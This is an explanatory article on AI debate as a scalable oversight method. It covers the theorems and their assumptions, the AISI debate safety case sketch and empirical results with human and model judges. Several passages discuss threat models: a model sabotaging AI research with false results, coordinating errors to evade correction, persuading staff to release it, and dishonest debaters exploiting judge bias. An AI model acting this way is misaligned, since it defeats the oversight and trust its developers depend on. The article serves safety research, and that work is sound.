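# Do Theoretical Results on AI Debate Transfer to Fallible Language Models?

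## How AI debate works and what its theorems assume

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Proponents hope that a debater facing an equally able opponent will do best by telling the truth, because the opponent gains by exposing a lie.

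Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of training on human feedback. An AI system can learn a task by imitating people who can do it, or from the ratings of people who can only recognise a good performance. But some work is too complicated for people even to rate, such as a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A second AI system could point out flaws in the proof, but a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the objection needs a critic too. In debate, AI systems continue to criticise each other's claims until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

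The proposal came with a theorem that a judge with modest computing power can correctly settle extremely hard questions by judging a debate between two perfect players. Theorists have since proved further results under other assumptions. All of these results concern idealised players. Language models make mistakes and have limited computing power, and researchers disagree about how much the theorems establish about them.

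### The rules and an example

Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The theory papers call the debaters Alice and Bob.

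Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

The judge's opinion doesn't reliably show when this debate should stop. After the opening answers, the judge may have forgotten about the passport and thought Bali was obviously right. After Alice's objection, the judge may have settled on Alaska, not knowing about the faster passport service. The debate therefore continues until one debater sees no further statement that would help their case.

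The rules also differ from those of ordinary conversation. A debater who changes position concedes, so Alice would have lost if she had answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks for each argument they leave unanswered.

### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

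A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices, temperatures, the time of year and much else. Each statement allows several replies, so the possible debates form a tree. If each turn offered ten sensible statements, there would be ten billion possible ten-turn debates. The correct answer depends on the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it.

The path is informative because Alice, who wants to win, chose it by attacking Bob's answer where she thinks it is weakest. If his answer survives, the judge has evidence that the attacks she didn't make were no stronger, since she would have gained by making a stronger one. This inference depends entirely on Alice's ability, because if she is a poor debater, the judge can learn little from Bob's survival about the branches she never explored.

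Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of continuations, but an amateur who watches two professionals play one game and counts the final score has some evidence about which player chose better moves. The paper's central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and use complexity theory to prove results in an idealised setting.

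### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. The main distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n², while an exponential method may take 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰. Theorists use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

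The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. One such question is whether a large number has a factor below some bound. Finding a factor may take a long search, but anyone who has one can confirm it with a single division.

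PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a machine can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions for which nobody knows a short proof, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, or what state a deterministic physical simulation reaches after exponentially many steps. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though no one has proved it.

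### How each statement adds a quantifier

To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". H reads q and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Both debaters have unlimited computing power.

With no statements at all, the judge must answer alone, and the verdict is H(q). That covers only P.

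When Alice makes one statement, x, a perfect Alice finds a winning statement whenever one exists. She therefore wins exactly when there exists (∃) an x with H(q, x) = 1. Since x serves as a proof that the judge checks, one statement expands the class of problems the judge can decide from P to NP.

Next, Bob may reply with a statement y. A perfect Bob finds a refutation whenever there is one, so a statement x now works only if H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Writing ∀ for "for all", Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. If Alice may answer Bob with a third statement z, she needs a suitable z for each y, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1. The order of the symbols matters because each debater chooses after seeing the earlier statements. Each further statement adds one symbol at the end, ∃ for Alice's turns and ∀ for Bob's.

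| Statements in the debate | Alice can force a win exactly when | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The classes Σ₂P, Σ₃P and so on are the levels of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder between NP and PSPACE.

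Exactly one debater can force a win in such a game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write out the winning condition for each side and note that the two are complementary by elementary logic. If no x defeats every y, then for every x there is some y that defeats it, so Bob has a winning plan whenever Alice has none.

### Why enough rounds reach PSPACE

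The last row of the table holds in both directions, so debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by playing through all the possible debates one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE doesn't limit time.

Conversely, a debate can settle what any machine with m bits of memory outputs. Those bits can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so the machine must finish within about 2ᵐ steps or loop forever. Suppose Alice claims that the machine ends on "yes". The judge cannot retrace 2ᵐ steps, so Alice states what the memory holds at the halfway point. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice does the same for that half, and they continue. Each exchange halves the disputed stretch, so after about m exchanges only one step remains, and the judge checks it against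 the machine's rules.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob never has a false half to choose. If it is false, at least one half must be false whatever midpoint she gives, because two true halves would make a true whole. Bob picks a false half each time until Alice is defending a single false step. Her choices of midpoint correspond to the formula's "there exists" quantifiers, and his choices of half correspond to its "for all" quantifiers. Irving and colleagues' two-sentence proof relies on a standard textbook for the general equivalence. They describe the halving debate as a way to run long simulations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying mathematical question to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

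For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which a computer can test quickly. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number for primality, instead of about 10³⁰.

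To know which half contains the error, Bob needs the true count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for such counts takes exponential time. The theorem assumes he has that time. A debater with limited computing power might not be able to find the error, a difficulty that theorists later named the obfuscated arguments problem. The halving debate also needs a deterministic process. If every step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose random outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely improbable, so Bob has no single false step to find.

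*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge can do even less work, measured by the number of bits the judge must read. Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total. The debaters in this model are again all-powerful.

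Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They draw the narrower lesson that, in principle, the strength of the models and the quality of their training limit what debate can achieve, but the judge's feedback does not.

### Human judgement as an oracle

One weakness of using the algorithm H to model a person is that everyone can see how H works, while nobody can write down how human judgement works. Later theory therefore represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes any small question, coded as a string of bits, and returns an answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let both the debaters and the judge consult the oracle. A debater's query represents the model using what it already knows about how people would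 answer, while a judge's query represents asking an actual person. Only the judge's queries take human time, so the goal is to keep those few.

The black box is also a reason to use two debaters. For exact mathematical problems, a theorem shows that a single untrusted machine can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer in PSPACE by answering the checker's randomly chosen questions. The theorem fails in general when the computation includes calls to a black box, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that competition between two machines still allows efficient checking there.

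A debate protocol sets the rules for the debaters and the judge. Theorists call a protocol correct when it is both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater, meaning one who makes only correct claims and follows the protocol, wins when defending a true claim, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a debater who defends a false claim loses to a suitable opponent. When the protocol involves chance, the judge must accept a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half, with a fixed gap between the two. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict then makes the probability of error as small as desired.

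Completeness and soundness describe what an honest debater can achieve, but not what debaters will do after training. Game theory addresses this with the concept of equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own strategy alone. The same applies in self-play, where copies of a model compete and each improves against the other; at an equilibrium, neither copy gains by changing its strategy alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly.

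A guarantee about dominant strategies is stronger than one about Stackelberg equilibria. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent, so a debater can adopt it without knowing whom it will face. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses a best reply, which may depend on the commitment in complicated ways. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable, and they design a protocol in which honesty is dominant for both debaters.

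### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport a pixel's value. The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, it is the best strategy.

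The researchers had trained the judge on pixels picked at random from the strokes of each digit. The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. Before every move, each debater tried out 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them. In one version, the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit. In the other, both debaters had to declare their digit before the first pixel, and the judge compared only those two. The researchers ran this second version against all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded.

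| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar need not declare a digit | Debate, both declare a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. With four pixels and no declared digit, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when the liar moved first. Whether the liar declared a digit mattered more than who moved first, because an honest debater who knows the lie in advance can pick pixels that count against that digit.

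OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that the debaters had knowledge the judge lacked, as a stand-in for abilities the judge lacked. The experiment therefore tested whether honest evidence has an advantage over misleading evidence when a poorly informed judge sees some of each. Honest evidence did have an advantage in this small setting. However, the comparison was with random pixels, so the experiment did not measure how debate would fare against a single well-informed adviser.

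The experiment left out much of what the theorem concerns. No debater broke a hard claim into easier ones, and none learned to debate, so the results are not evidence about whether training produces honesty. The judge was also fallible, unlike the theorem's judge. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules let a debater reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so it could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

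They also built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal play the honest side usually won, but the researchers left a formal experiment to later work.

### What the 2018 theorem takes for granted

A theorem about debate transfers to real models if its conclusion holds for them because its assumptions hold closely enough. A debate between language models that happens to produce right answers for some other reason is not a case of transfer. The theorem of Irving and colleagues rests on five assumptions:

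- Both debaters have unlimited computing power.
- Both debaters play optimally, so that each finds a winning statement whenever one exists.
- The judge is right on every question small enough to reach it.
- Each debater has the whole transcript so far in view when it chooses its next statement.
- The contest is strictly zero-sum, so that one debater gains exactly what the other loses.

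## The view that the theorems give conditional guarantees whose conditions can be checked

Real language models do not meet at least the first three of these assumptions. Debate theorists take this as a reason to look for better theorems. They read each theorem as a claim that honesty is the winning strategy if the debaters, the judge and the training meet certain conditions. A proof then identifies rules under which honesty would win and gives experimenters a list of conditions to test.

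The main proponents are Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute until 2026, and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. Since 2018 they have mostly worked on replacing unrealistic conditions with milder ones. The original theorem assumed that the honest debater had exponential time. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of simulation steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. Experiments with human debaters had by then exposed another problem, obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this with prover-estimator debate, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates their probabilities. Their proof that honesty wins in this protocol requires a new condition, stability,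 which means that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the main claim.

### Why theorists start from proofs

Developers want to use debate to supervise systems more capable than people, but can only experiment on the systems they have. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways to learn about more capable systems in advance. Researchers can study the best current models, as AI companies do, design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to matter later, or write down a mathematical model of the future system and prove things about it.

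Irving gave debate as an example of what studying current models misses. People can argue for hours and trade hundreds of points, but current models, he said, lose accuracy and break down after a few turns. Experiments on them therefore show little about how a long debate between strong players would end.

Irving also doubts that good behaviour reliably carries over to new situations. Around 2022, a DeepMind team trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it on poetry, its answers still weren't racist, but it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better, and Irving agreed that they might, but he thought developers should rely on generalisation less than they do. One anecdote about an early chatbot is weak evidence about later models, but it shows the kind of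 failure he wants an argument to rule out.

### From debate training to safe behaviour

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the theorists' most detailed account of how a proof could support a real decision. Its four authors, including Irving, all worked at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Pfau explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that AISI's alignment team used such sketches to divide a large problem into parts that researchers could test.

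In the scenario, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The authors expect such a run to replace one or two weeks of human work. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate and defends four claims:

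1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, one that holds against every alternative policy and not only against small changes.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Once the model is in use, its error rate doesn't rise above a limit ε, set a little higher than ε′.
4. A model with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

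The third claim addresses the risk that a model behaves well in training and differently afterwards. The company keeps training the model while using it, putting every answer and action through debate and updating the model at regular intervals.

### Why the setting must be low-stakes

The first three claims limit how often the model errs, but not how much harm an error does. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to what the researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes settings. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the model makes before the next update. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, so that the model cannot do much damage before training corrects it. Over T decisions, the authors suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, would be at most of the order of

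ρk√T + ρε′T.

The term ρk√T accounts for delayed correction, and its average over all T decisions shrinks towards zero as T grows. The term ρε′T accounts for errors that debate fails to catch, and its average stays at ρε′ however long training continues with the same flawed reward.

The argument for the fourth claim starts from the worst case, in which the model chooses its remaining errors and coordinates them. The argument works only if sabotage would take more bad actions than the model could get away with in one run. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad, this means effective sabotage would have to require comfortably more than about 20 bad actions. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. But a model that grows more capable during use might need fewer bad actions, or it might mislead its readers with statements that are technically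 true.

When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, a commenter predicted that the AI systems would talk a human into releasing them. A co-author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest, because persuasion or tampering could undo the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues also accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. They hope that an earlier system, used under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

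### Which links the theorems support

The debate theorems are relevant only to the first two claims. The second claim needs an indirect argument, because nobody can check a superhuman model's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that explores the whole tree of possible debates and has a simulated human judge evaluate every branch. M would take far too much computation to run. They want a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separate evidence that M's answers are true.

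| Claim | What the company must show | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters with realistic computing power can play at equilibrium | A proof |
| 1 | Training has settled | Diminishing returns from training; outputs that look reasonable |
| 1 | Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak evidence from simpler games |
| 1 | Training has not stopped at a worse equilibrium | Guarantees about exploration, which nobody knows how to obtain |
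| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | A proof |
| 2 | Splitting questions into subclaims leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| 2 | The simulated judge has little systematic bias | Trial debates with people; tests of the simulation |
| 2 | Slight changes to M leave its answers true (stability) | None yet |
| 3 | The error rate stays low in use | Continued training through debate |
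| 4 | The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | Threat modelling; an estimate of the number of bad actions |

Only two of the ten rows require a proof, and neither proof was complete in 2025. For prover-estimator debate, the authors want to show that the second debater needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the first. They say it is unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

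A proof that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show that training will find it. The authors' evidence on this point comes from tabular games, which are simple enough that every option can be listed in a table. A computer can find the equilibria of these games quickly, but debates between language models are not tabular. The authors think the most likely failure is that models avoid exploring strategies that training would reward, but they call this "mostly a hunch".

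The condition about subclaims can fail as well. A dishonest debater could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere. A judge who looks at each subclaim separately may find nothing wrong, so M itself would accept a false conclusion. Prover-estimator debate has no defence against this trick, although its authors hope to combine it with protocols that have one.

A failure of stability would be less dangerous, because the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question rather than a false one. The company would get fewer answers, and if most of its questions were unstable, the method would have little value.

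### Irving's two questions

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented their protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about biased judges. Suppose people always rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Could a dishonest debater win by choosing subclaims to suit that bias? Irving replied that debate is a way of speeding up a huge computation such as M. Its safety then depends on two questions:

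1. Is the full computation safe under every perturbation, meaning every slightly altered version of it?
2. Does training for debate produce one of those versions?

For example, suppose a claim splits into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again. In the full computation, the judge answers all thousand questions at the bottom of the tree, while a debate follows a single path to one of them. If the judge favours cheerful claims, many of the thousand answers will be biased in the same direction, and the full computation may reach a false conclusion. A debate that reproduced the computation perfectly would satisfy the second condition and still give the false answer.

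The theorems help mainly with the second question. The first depends on how human judgement behaves when thousands of small verdicts are combined. Irving hopes that protocols can be made robust to some kinds of systematic error, but he called bias "a big issue". He pointed out that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

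This worry affects the safety case directly, since Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected human judgement to be less biased there. In 2026, three of the four and a new co-author published *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues), which argues that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even without intending sabotage.

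The same forum discussion revealed a condition missing from the paper. Another commenter asked what happens when the first debater knows where a flaw is and the second doesn't. Irving answered that the proof gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model or very similar models. If the first debater were much stronger or very different, it could make arguments that the second could not refute. He admitted that theorists had taken this condition for granted for years. A developer can largely meet it by using two copies of one model, but the omission shows that a published theorem's list of conditions may be incomplete.

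### Debate in Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. Brown-Cohen was a core contributor. The plan has two lines of defence against models that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. The first is to train an aligned model, starting with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems. Debate is one such method. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, so that harm stays limited even if debate doesn't produce an honest model or training fails in some other way.

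Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They also assume that capabilities will grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase. Developers could then test each generation of models and correct mistaken assumptions before the next.

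Irving expects a more abrupt change, in which evidence from models at or below human level may stop applying once models surpass the people who supervise them. The value of a theorem depends heavily on who is right. If progress is gradual, experiments can reveal a failing assumption while its effects are still small, but if it is abrupt, developers may have to rely on arguments they made beforehand.

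### Does a chain of untested conditions guarantee anything?

Critics can object that a guarantee with this many open conditions guarantees nothing yet. If each of the four main claims had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%, and nobody has measured the real probabilities. The conditions may not be independent either. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues warn that if researchers misjudge how pieces of evidence are correlated, the overall assessment can be wrong even though no single piece is.

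Some critics add that most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. A commenter on AISI's forum post argued that fully solving the exploration problem would mean getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people can verify, and that this would be nearly as hard as aligning it. Beth Barnes, who ran the human experiments that uncovered obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. As she understood the stability condition, it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

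The theorists largely accept that they have no guarantee today. Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not that strong with current techniques". Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that no method in use definitely works at scale, and that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that other forms of AI-assisted supervision could face the same problem, so abandoning debate might not avoid it. Buhl and colleagues also argue that stating the conditions makes them easier to study. For example, whether a model is passing up large rewards in training is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming. A safety case could also combine debate with independent evidence, so that no single argument has to be conclusive.

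In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others launched Resolution, a non-profit research organisation, to pursue this programme alongside other approaches. The founders want to bring training methods as close as possible to those with proven guarantees, "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". They say debate is useless if it has safe equilibria that practical training cannot reach. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the aim is either to make progress towards more confidence in alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

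This reply justifies using the theorems to guide research, but nearly meeting a theorem's conditions is reassuring only if someone knows how much error each shortfall causes. Buhl and colleagues can estimate the effect of a given error rate, but they don't know how much judge bias would be too much. Developers can already compare judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, and can check whether training has levelled off. As of 2025, Buhl and colleagues had no established test for stability or exploration.

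## The view that experiments with real judges should lead

Experimenters can already measure how often a judge who has read a debate picks the right answer, and they start there. They would develop debate by trying it on real judges and fixing what goes wrong, using theory to support that work.

In the forum discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Beth Barnes argued for putting experiments first. She was more excited about experiments that could make debate work in practice than about pure theory, although she thought a mixture of the two could help. Her own experiments with people support this view, because they exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the assumptions of the 2018 theorem had ruled out.

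Experiments are also needed to learn how common obfuscated arguments are. Barnes described two hopes. One is that these arguments rarely come up in practice, and the other is that a protocol can separate the questions where they could arise from those where they couldn't. A proof might establish the second, but the first depends on real questions and real debaters. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, said he expects language models to carry over usable behaviour from checkable questions to looser ones. For him, the practical value of debate therefore depends on how many resources it takes to make answers to the looser questions more reliable.

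Theorems are also a poor way to choose between methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) starts from the problem that proponents of debate and of other scalable oversight methods make rival theoretical claims. An experiment can test all the methods on the same questions, whereas proofs that rest on different assumptions can't settle which one a developer should use.

### Barnes's standard of success

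Barnes also criticized how people usually run these experiments. Most studies test whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a modest difference takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She would rather use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply, and test whether they reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". Irving agreed, saying that this kind of high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

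Suppose judges are right 84% of the time with debate and 74% without it. Researchers need about 250 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Suppose instead that a developer needs judges to be right 99% of the time. Two wrong verdicts in the first 20 debates would make that hard to believe, because judges that good would make two or more mistakes in 20 less than 2% of the time. Confirming the 99% figure would take about 300 debates without a mistake. A few long, careful debates can therefore show that a method falls short of Barnes's standard, but not that it meets it.

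A method can also beat its baseline by ten points and still leave the judge wrong on one question in six. A judge's error rate can differ from that of a model trained on the judge's verdicts, but the model can learn to exploit mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly.

### Gaps in information and gaps in reasoning

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can check. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes sandwiching as the dominant way around this problem. In sandwiching, a non-expert judge uses debate to answer questions that experts can already answer. If the non-expert reaches expert accuracy, that is some evidence that an expert using debate could exceed it. Sandwiching can't test this extrapolation from non-experts to experts.

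The judge in such an experiment has to be weaker than the debaters, and researchers have arranged this in two ways. In an information gap, the judge lacks facts that the debaters have, such as the contents of a story that only the debaters have read. In a reasoning gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at working out what follows from it, as a novice would be when reading the same computer program as an expert.

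A debater can close an information gap by quoting the right sentence, but has to close a reasoning gap by turning a hard inference into steps the judge can check. The 2018 theorem is about reasoning gaps, since its judge knows the question and the rules but has too little computing power to find the answer alone.

Experimenters also have to choose what to compare debate with, and they usually choose consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, where people can't tell true answers from false ones. A stricter comparison is to let the judge answer alone.

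### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Other people, who hadn't read the full text, saw both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

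*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with skilled debaters and a longer exchange. Of the 19 participants, 12 came from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Only the debaters had read the story, and the judge usually began with no idea which of two answers was right. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and stop at any point, with a small penalty of 0.05 points for each extra round.

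Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime.

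When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. By contrast, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got language models to debate much better on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo produced 16 candidate arguments, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept the best 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

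| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debate, people judge (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debates, people judge (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debates, people judge (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debates, a language model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

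A language model that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. People judged better than models in every format. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between human and model judges, in an experiment on prior beliefs.

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament between 20 versions of their debaters. The more persuasive a debater was, the larger its advantage when it defended the correct answer, and the more accurate the judge became. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Michael considers the debate trend the kind of evidence that scalable oversight needs, because it suggests that making debaters stronger will help the judge. He also pointed out a problem with the consultancy half of the comparison,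 since the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. According to Michael, the debate trend later held up in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better-calibrated judge and trained debaters.

### Results when the judge can see everything

These gains may come mostly from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any relevant passage helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both kinds of gap. They turned nine existing sets of questions into choices between two answers. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated,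 and four models of different strengths judged.

When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat the judge's unaided answer for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked even better than debate.

Most of the benefit disappeared when there was no hidden article. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that debate clearly helped. Debate made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

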